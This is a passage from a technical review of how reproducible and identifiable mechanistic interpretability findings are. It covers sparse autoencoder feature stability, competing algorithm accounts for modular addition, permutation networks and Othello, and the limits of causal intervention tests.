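Features found in more runs had higher detection scores on average, but some features that did not recur also had good labels. One direction, labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words.

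*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports more agreement between runs. Its researchers trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if it had a match there with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Paulo and Belrose used a different model and dictionary size, and found that larger dictionaries overlap less.

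The unstable features were also less important. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. The labels of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

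The design of the SAE also affects stability. With the older penalty on total activity, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Stability is not a sufficient goal, because a dictionary that used the same random directions every time would be perfectly stable, but we would learn nothing about the network from it.

More training data helps SAEs arrive at the same features, though the usual measures do not show how much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference's much earlier. Label scores didn't rise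 steadily with the amount of data, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher. Someone who looked only at reconstruction and label scores could have stopped at 5 million tokens without knowing that nearly all the features would change with more training.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training on a random part of the data will eventually give the same features as training on all of it. One condition is identifiability, which here means that every best solution to the training problem contains the same features. If different dictionaries are equally good, more data won't determine which one the SAE learns. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the share of unstable features fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

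### When the subspace recurs but the feature does not

A feature may fail to recur because it is an artifact of the SAE, or because two SAEs divided up the same part of the activation space differently. Suppose a network uses a three-dimensional subspace. One SAE might learn directions along the three axes, while another learns the diagonal (1, 1, 1)/√3 and two other directions. The diagonal's cosine similarity to each axis is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it would count as having no match even though both sets of directions span the same subspace.

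*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested this idea on artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the SAEs learned directions concentrated in a similar low-dimensional region.

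In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also spanned much the same subspace. This is evidence that the features reflect something in the activations, but it gives little support to their individual labels. The subspace is also large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full activation space by the researchers' measure, compared with 80% for the stable features. The researchers acknowledge that their artificial example shows one way instability can arise and may not explain every unstable feature.

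### Larger dictionaries

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features more systematically. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text when the dictionary was larger. If larger dictionaries only made divisions like this, researchers could treat them as more detailed descriptions of the same structure.

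Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that some features in larger SAEs also add information that smaller SAEs lack. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 directions, and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A feature that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction had added missing information, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. The SAE with 1,536 directions had 657 features without a close match in the one with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

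Larger SAEs also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. SAE training rewards using fewer features at once, so it favours the nine combinations even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

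Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. The second SAE described each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four directions from its own set of 2,304. A feature labelled "Albert Einstein" broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The parts of a rugby feature included directions for words beginning with R and references to Ireland. GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time when given the labels of its parts, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is incomplete.

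Even if "Einstein" accurately describes when that feature is active, we can't conclude that the network has a unit for Einstein, because a smaller dictionary might have described the same activations with "scientist" and "Germany". Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, and they are uncertain whether networks have a single correct set of units.

### Comparing methods

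Researchers can compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the earlier example from Mechanistic Validity, circuits of 26 and 24 heads had 20 in common, so J was 0.67. If the heads in both circuits were picked at random from the 144 available, the circuits would have about 4.3 in common on average (24 × 26/144), and J would be about 0.09.

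Suppose that 16 of the 20 common heads are active on almost any language task. Without them, the circuits have ten and eight heads, with four in common, and J falls to 4/14, or 0.29. Most of the apparent agreement came from heads that have no special connection with the task.

A low overlap can also be misleading. If one method returns ten heads and the other returns those ten plus 16 more, J is only 0.38, even though the second method found every head the first one did. Comparing lists of heads can also miss agreement when networks carry out the same algorithm with different components. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which circuits kept roughly the same algorithm during training and across model sizes while the components carrying it out changed.

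Two methods can also agree completely and both be wrong. Suppose the true circuit has 30 heads, and 10 of them carry information that is the same in every prompt, such as that the next word should be a name. Any method that replaces activations with values from other prompts in the set will leave this information in place. Two such methods could therefore both return only the other 20 heads, giving an overlap of 1 even though each missed a third of the circuit.

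Approximations can cause the same problem. To save time, some methods estimate the effect of replacing a head's activation h with h′ by multiplying h′ − h by the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a very small change in h. Suppose an attention head puts 99.9% of its weight on one token. Small changes to its attention scores barely affect that weight, so the gradient is close to zero, but a full replacement might move the weight to another token. Every method that relies on this gradient would underestimate the effect.

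Paulo and Belrose report a case where agreement between SAEs probably had a hidden common cause. Other researchers had matched features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection called Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably depended on this. The matched SAEs were trained on different layers' activations, but because they shared a seed, they were not independent.

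### Modular addition: clocks and pizzas

Research teams have proposed different explanations of the same kind of small network trained on mathematical tasks. Agreement between teams should be easier to interpret for these networks than for large language models, where nobody knows the correct explanation, because researchers can test the small networks on every possible input and mathematicians already understand the tasks completely.

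Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network adds numbers modulo 113. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, (cos ωa, sin ωa), where ω sets how far each step moves around the circle. It then needs the angle of the sum, which it can get by multiplying coordinates:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

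In the clock algorithm, the score for each possible answer c is proportional to cos ω(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the right answer.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later proposed that some networks use a different method, the pizza algorithm, which adds the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates:

(cos ωa, sin ωa) + (cos ωb, sin ωb) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2))

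The result points halfway between the two numbers, so its direction gives half the angle of the sum. But its length depends on how far apart the numbers are. If they lie on opposite sides of the circle, they cancel out and leave no information about the sum. In the version of this algorithm described by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, the score for c is proportional to:

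|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos ω(a + b − c)

A network using it needs several values of ω, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

Both sides therefore had a working algorithm, but the two formulas make different predictions. A network using the pizza algorithm should be less confident when a and b are far apart on its circles, while for a network using the clock algorithm the distance shouldn't matter. Zhong and colleagues linked the clock to networks that learn where to attend and the pizza to networks with uniform attention, and concluded that a network's architecture can determine which algorithm it learns.

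*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network with a single algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, you can identify a number from 0 to 14 if you know its remainders after division by 3 and by 5, for example. This can't work exactly modulo 59, because 59 is prime. But a neuron whose activity completes 15 cycles over the 59 numbers repeats about every 59/15 = 3.93 steps. If it is strongly active at a, it is also strongly active at a + 4 and a − 4, so it gives something close to a remainder after division by 4. Neurons with other frequencies give other approximate remainders, and the remainders together identify the sum. The paper finds this pattern in a clock network and a pizza network, although their individual neurons differ.

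In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) group all the neurons that belong to one learned representation and study the shape of their joint activity. After comparing hundreds of circuits, they conclude that the two architectures use the same algorithm, with geometrically and topologically equivalent representations.

The answer changed because the unit of comparison changed. The differences between individual neurons remain, so the clock and pizza descriptions were at least partly about something in the networks. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the claim that the two architectures learn different algorithms was false.

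Resolving disagreements this way is risky because a description can be so general that it fits every solution. For example, every network that adds correctly can be described as performing addition. The approximate remainder account avoids this problem because it makes predictions that don't follow from correct answers alone, such as which other numbers will activate a neuron. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of level (neuron, circuit or population) as a hypothesis and revising it when researchers find what stays the same between runs.

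### Multiplying permutations: matrices or cosets?

Two teams trained the same kind of network to calculate products of permutations and explained it in different ways. A permutation is a rearrangement, and five items have 120 of them. Applying one permutation after another gives a third, called their product. Each neuron in the network's single hidden layer adds a number that depends on the left input permutation to a number that depends on the right one, and applies a ReLU. The output weights turn the neurons' activity into 120 scores, one for each possible answer.

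Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, started from the clock algorithm and generalised it. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. Such an assignment is called a representation. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the two inputs, a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for ab.
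3. For each possible answer c, multiply this by the matrix for the inverse of c and add up the diagonal. The total is largest when c = ab, because the result is then the identity matrix.

Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for their algorithm. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 output scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%. The input weights used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number needed to store the two representations. The researchers could also extract the matrix for ab from the hidden layer, and removing the components that should matter under their algorithm destroyed the network's performance. Networks with different random seeds learned different sets of representations. The researchers concluded that the algorithm was universal but that the choice of representations was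 largely arbitrary.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design on the same task. They looked at individual neurons and noticed that the numbers a neuron adds together take only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, here a set of permutations that share a property, such as moving the item in place 5 to place 1.

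One of their examples shows how a neuron can use this. Suppose the right permutation is applied first and moves the item in place 5 to place j, and the left one then moves the item in place k to place 1. The product moves the item from place 5 to place 1 only if j = k. The neuron receives one input of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for j = 1 to 5, and another of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for k = 1 to 5. These sum to zero exactly when j = k. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. When either neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that moves the item from place 5 to place 1. Together, such neurons for all 25 pairs of places can identify the product.

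Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. In more than 99% of neurons, grouping the permutations by coset reduced the variation in the neuron's values, usually to almost nothing. In 126 of the 128 five-item networks, removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged.

They also reinterpreted the evidence for the matrix algorithm, proving that counting how many cosets two permutations share can produce output scores that correlate with those Chughtai and colleagues predicted, without any matrix multiplication. They found no evidence of the matrix lookup or the multiplication except for the simplest representation, which records only whether a permutation is even or odd.

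### Interventions that could not decide

Stander and colleagues then tested the coset account by changing the networks. If the account was right, for example, reversing the sign of the numbers from one input would ruin performance, but reversing the sign for both inputs would not. The results matched their predictions, and they took this as confirmation.

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the numbers modulo 53 have no cosets of the kind the proposed algorithm requires, so these networks cannot be using it. The experiment is therefore a null control for the interventions. The table gives average accuracy over 128 runs for each task.

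| Change to the network | Permutations of five items | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change was less informative than it had seemed. It lowered the loss, which the matrix algorithm didn't predict, but it also lowered the loss in the networks that add modulo 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset account, though failing them would have been strong evidence against it.

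If networks that add modulo a prime use approximate cosets, as the later work suggests, the two kinds of network may respond alike in this control because their algorithms are related. The control still shows that the interventions cannot confirm the exact algorithm that Stander and colleagues described.

### Proving that an explanation accounts for performance

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons, and that the two descriptions are compatible. The matrices of a representation can permute a small set of vectors. For permutations of four items, one such set is the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five items, one is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Permutations that move a given vector to the same position form a coset, which is why a neuron's values are constant on cosets. Because those vectors belong to a single representation,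 the neuron's values also come from that representation.

In the combined account, each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors b and b′ from the set. For inputs x and y, a group of such neurons gives each possible answer z the score:

score(z) = −Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

The sum runs over all pairs, ρ gives the matrix for a permutation, and a is a fixed vector. If z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that changes nothing, so the first factor is the dot product of b and b′. This is largest when b = b′, but then the ReLU factor is zero, so nothing is subtracted. For a wrong answer, the matrix can move b′ onto a different vector b. The first factor is then large for that pair, whose ReLU factor may not be zero. If it isn't, the wrong answer loses points.

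To test the account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof about the network's accuracy. They wrote a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and an explanation and works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it finds a lower limit M on the gap between the idealised network's score for the right answer and its best score for a wrong one.
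3. It calculates an upper limit L on how much the real network's scores could reduce this gap.
4. If M is greater than L, the real network must give the right answer.

For example, if M is 10 and L is 6, the real network's gap is at least 4. The real network's accuracy is at least the share of input pairs that pass. This guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, because the verifier always checks the idealised network against the real weights. But a false explanation usually makes the guarantee useless, because a large difference between the two networks makes L large.

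Running the network on all 14,400 input pairs gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, so an explanation has to give a good guarantee with less computation. The combined account does this by using symmetry. Its idealised network has the same gap for every pair of inputs, so the verifier needs to calculate the gap only once.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for the full check. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. A verifier based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. The matrix account didn't specify how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication, so it gave no useful guarantee either.

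All 100 networks had the properties that the earlier teams had reported, so someone checking only for those would have thought that every network fit the combined account. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a guarantee departed from it, for instance because some pairs of vectors were missing. They don't claim to understand those networks.

The combined account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The first can use a set of five vectors and so needs at least 25 neurons, one for each pair. The second needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons. More generally, the fewer vectors a representation needs, the more often networks learn it.

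Both earlier accounts were therefore incomplete, and the claim that the network multiplies matrices has the least support. Chughtai and colleagues could extract the product matrix from the hidden layer, which shows that the layer contained this information but doesn't show that the network used the proposed steps to calculate its answer.

A strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but failing to prove one is weaker evidence against it, because the problem may lie in how the explanation was translated into a verifier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. The method has succeeded here only on tiny networks with a precisely defined task. Before it could test a label such as "deception feature", researchers would need to state mathematically what the network should do.

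### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours?

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict moves in Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and capture each other's by turning them over. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no picture of the board. Leask and colleagues note that Li's team found that the network represents the state of the board anyway.

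The evidence came from probing the network's activations for the state of each square. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, did poorly at telling black, white and empty squares apart, but probes with a hidden layer did well. This suggested that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form.

Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the first study, reached a different conclusion with Nanda and Andrew Lee in 2023. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), and these probes succeeded.

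A little algebra shows why both results occurred. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" if m = c × p is +1. Suppose the network stores m and p along two separate directions. The colour is then c = m × p:

| m (mine or yours) | p (whose turn) | c (colour) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
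| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe for colour fails because no weighted sum of m and p gives the right sign in all four rows. A probe with a hidden layer can calculate the product itself. Its success shows that colour can be worked out from the activations, but the probe, rather than the network, may be performing the nonlinear step. A linear probe for colour should work if researchers look only at positions where black is about to move, because "mine" and "black" then mean the same thing.

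Both teams changed activations in ways that made the network's moves fit an altered board, so interventions alone did not settle which account was right. The second account is supported by the fact that a much simpler probe could read the board once the researchers changed the categories. The first study was right that the network keeps track of the board but wrong about how. Black and white are the obvious categories for someone watching a game. But the network has to predict the next move for alternating players, and it can use the same rule for both if it records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Other teams that repeated the first study with new seeds and more data would have confirmed its mistake if they had kept probing for black and white.

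## Can contradictory explanations pass the same causal tests?

Interventions can help check labels that reflect whoever wrote them, because nobody's concepts or memory of the literature can change what the network does after researchers patch or remove a component. But both Othello teams changed activations and got the moves they expected, although one described the board in terms of black and white and the other in terms of "mine" and "yours". Partly random dictionaries also did well on a test of editing facts. If several incompatible explanations would pass the same intervention test, a team that tries only one will see it succeed, and the team's framing may determine which one it tries.

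### From mattering to having a role

Suppose patching an attention head in GPT-2 Small lowers the score gap between "Mary" and "John". This shows that the head matters for the task, which Hu and colleagues call causal relevance. It doesn't show what the head does. The head might raise the score of "Mary" or lower the score of "John", and patching it would shrink the gap either way. To tell these roles apart, researchers could compare each name's score with the scores of names not in the prompt. More generally, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities should change, where and when, and which should stay roughly the same.

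The size of an effect can also mislead, because the rest of the system reacts to the intervention. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing normally when one song region in the brain is suddenly silenced but recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. Someone who had seen only the first experiment might have concluded that the birds can't sing without it. Language models also compensate for ablated heads, as GPT-2 Small does with its backup name movers, and the amount of compensation varies from input to input. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the ablated head had a small role.

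Showing that a component belongs to a particular algorithm takes still more evidence, because an algorithm also specifies how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, a motor area in each half of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. The comparison suggests that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

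Wang and colleagues found that patching the S-inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit changed where the name mover heads attended. This is evidence that the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads. To support the whole algorithm, researchers would also have to predict the results of changing several parts together and check whether a different algorithm predicts the same results.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

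In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether current standards of evidence leave only one explanation, a property called identifiability. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (NAND). The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit.

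They searched in two directions, first by finding circuits and then interpreting them. They ran each part of the network alone and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. A reading counted as valid if translating activations into zeros and ones and then applying the gates gave the same values as running the network and translating afterwards. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings, or 45,543 in total.

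In the second direction, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that might carry out its steps. The test here is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which compares the network with the algorithm after the same exchange. Take the algorithm that combines OR and NAND, with (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input. On the base input, both gates give 1, so the answer is 1. On the source input, NAND gives 0. If we run the algorithm on the base input but use the source's value for NAND, the answer becomes 0. The researchers do the same to the network. They record the supposed NAND neurons on (1, 1), paste those activations into a run on (0, 1), and check whether the output is now 0. Then:

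IIA = (pairs of inputs for which network and algorithm agree after the exchange) / (all pairs of inputs)

XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 ordered pairs of inputs. An IIA of 1 means the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 pairs. The researchers tried only two algorithms in this network and found 159 ways of placing them that had an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

Another XOR network in the paper shows how one neuron can have two meanings. One of its circuits had 24 valid readings. In half of them, the first hidden neuron was NAND and the second was NOR, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. In the other half, the gates were swapped. Both readings of the first neuron are consistent because its activity falls into three ranges but a logic gate has only two values, so the neuron's meaning depends on where one divides the ranges.

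| Inputs that are on | Activity of the first neuron | Line at −0.003 | Line at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting gate | | NAND | NOR |

An intervention could settle this, though consistency alone can't. Suppose we paste the first neuron's activity on (0, 0) into a run on (0, 1). If the neuron computes NAND, its value is 1 in both cases, so the output should stay the same. If it computes NOR, its value changes from 0 to 1, and the output should change from 1 to 0.

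The search that used interventions left far fewer candidates in this network. The consistency test had accepted 114,230 readings across 59 circuits, while only four of the 56 XOR formulas tested with interventions had perfect IIA, with 12 placements between them. The comparison is rough because the two searches covered different sets of candidates. Six of the 12 placements are also just rewordings of the other six, with the same neurons but zeros and ones exchanged. All 12 locate AND, or its negation, in the same neuron. They differ mainly in which of two other neurons holds OR and in whether the algorithm includes a redundant step.

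As the researchers increased the hidden layers from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one valid reading of a circuit. For the larger counts, the researchers examined only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network, so the true numbers are higher.

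Training a network on more tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations for it. When the same three-neuron layers had to compute several logic gates at once, the number fell significantly up to four gates, with no clear change after that. This gives some hope that language models, which use the same components for many tasks, will have fewer competing explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

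These results give a team that starts with an algorithm reason to question how it chose that algorithm. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers have no systematic way to choose candidates, so they propose a few by hand. A candidate's perfect score is a fact about the network, but it may have no rival only because nobody thought of one.

### What an unrestricted map can do

In larger networks, researchers don't expect each variable of an algorithm to have its own neurons, so they apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They exchange some of those numbers between two runs, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the map so that the network's outputs after the exchange match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researchers are therefore searching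 for a location that will pass the test, rather than testing one they fixed in advance.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, this search can always succeed. Any algorithm for a task will match any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
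- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer produce that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If every input has its own activations, the map can treat each input separately and set the numbers reserved for a variable to whatever value the algorithm requires. After the exchange, the map must produce activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that they exist. The map may have to contain a full account of the task and the network, so the match is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

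Othello gives a simple version of this. Suppose again that the network stores m (mine or yours) and p (whose turn it is) as +1 or −1, so that a disc's colour is m × p. Now use the map:

(m, p) → (m × p, p)

Applying this map twice gives back m and p, so it is invertible. We turn a black disc white by changing the sign of the first number and converting back. This changes m, and the network's moves will fit the new board. With this map, an explanation in terms of black and white passes the test perfectly, although the network stores only "mine" and "yours". A linear map could not do this, because it can't multiply m by p.

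Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a version of the indirect object task, using an algorithm whose only internal variable is the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, they reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them after training, though less accurately. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not guarantee these results.

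The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task around training step 3,000. With the most complex map, IIA was nearly perfect at every step, including the first. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance. A researcher using the complex map would have reported finding the algorithm in a model that couldn't yet do the task.

The same happened in a small network that judges whether two pairs of items have the same relation, equal or unequal. With linear maps, the variables for whether each pair is equal were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS study. That difference had seemed to show where the network uses these variables. With nonlinear maps, the difference disappeared, and IIA was above 80% even for an untrained network.

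Restricting the map to linear functions avoids these results, but it assumes that the network stores each variable along its own set of directions. Networks apparently store some concepts in other ways, and a linear search could miss them. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption for the Pythia models because the linear results tracked the model's learning, but they say they cannot justify it formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task. If most researchers assume linearity, their agreement about which variables a network contains may partly reflect that assumption.

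Testing a map on new inputs is a better check. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The maps that scored 100% were also tested on prompts outside their training data, but those prompts apparently used names the maps had been trained on. Held-out examples are therefore useful only if they differ in whatever the map could have memorised.

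### A patch that opens a new route

Even a linear map that works on new names can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined patches along a single direction v of length 1. Such a patch replaces activations h with:

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Here h′ is the network's activations on the other input. In their simplest example, a network turns an input x into three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), then adds twice the second number to the third, so it outputs x. The third number carries x to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

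We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third number. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third number would give the same output. Here, though, variation in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, has activated the second number, which is normally inactive. Someone who looked only at the output might conclude that the patched direction normally carries the input.

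Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about which name came first. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the signal inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then measured how much patching along each direction reduced the logit difference. At 100%, the model no longer favours the right name on average, and above 100% it favours the wrong one.

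| What they patched | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that matters to later components | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the second row uses what the name movers read in place of everything later components might use. The residual stream results are similar in all three rows, as expected if the direction carried the signal. The effect in the MLP depended mostly on including a part that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the entire MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer.

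Many such directions can exist because this MLP reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Their test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates, so the result wasn't due to memorised names.

They found the same thing with facts. Patching one direction in an MLP could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they patched the entire MLP or left out the inert part of the direction. They also showed that, in many layers, a popular method of editing facts is nearly equivalent to this kind of patch. This helps explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

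### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think Makelov and colleagues have found a fact about how networks represent information.

They first apply the test to the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. In the three-number network, this direction is (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. Patching from 5 into 1 along the complete direction gives 5, but patching along the second part alone gives only 1.8. By this test, the direction that carries the signal would also look illusory.

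The objection to the test is sound, because an explanation can describe how the signal travels and still lose most of its effect when researchers remove an inert part. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small example, where describing the same three numbers with different axes makes the "illusory" direction look like the natural one. But they also have other evidence for their case about GPT-2. Patching the whole MLP had almost no useful effect, and a direction in a random MLP worked even better than the one in the trained MLP. The second result is a failed null control, so success at this location is not evidence that the MLP learned to carry the signal.

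Wu and colleagues also argue that DAS had found nothing in the MLP. Measured by IIA, patches there succeeded at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. In earlier work on another model, they had seen IIA values of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by almost half is important even if it seldom changes the answer. The patch that succeeded 4.2% of the time also reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, so whether DAS found something depends on the measure.

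Another possibility is that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the signal but normally cancel each other out, so that patching one of them reveals a real effect. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then need such a pair. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that their argument assumes attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units. If we could combine activations from both into new units, it would be much harder to call the MLP direction illusory.

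Everyone in this dispute accepts that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about whether an explanation must also describe what the network does without intervention. A name such as "position signal" normally implies such a description, and on that reading the name is not justified for the MLP direction.

### Choices and assumptions behind a causal score

How researchers remove components can also change a result. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that activation patching results depend on how researchers alter the input and which measure they use. The same problem affects scores for a whole circuit. Suppose a circuit adds 3 to the logit difference and a component outside it adds 2 on every prompt, so the full model's logit difference is 5.

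- If researchers set the outside component to zero, the circuit keeps 3 out of 5, so its faithfulness is 60%.
- If they use the component's average over the task's prompts, it still adds 2, and faithfulness is 100%.
- If they use its average over ordinary text, which might be 0.5, faithfulness is 70%.

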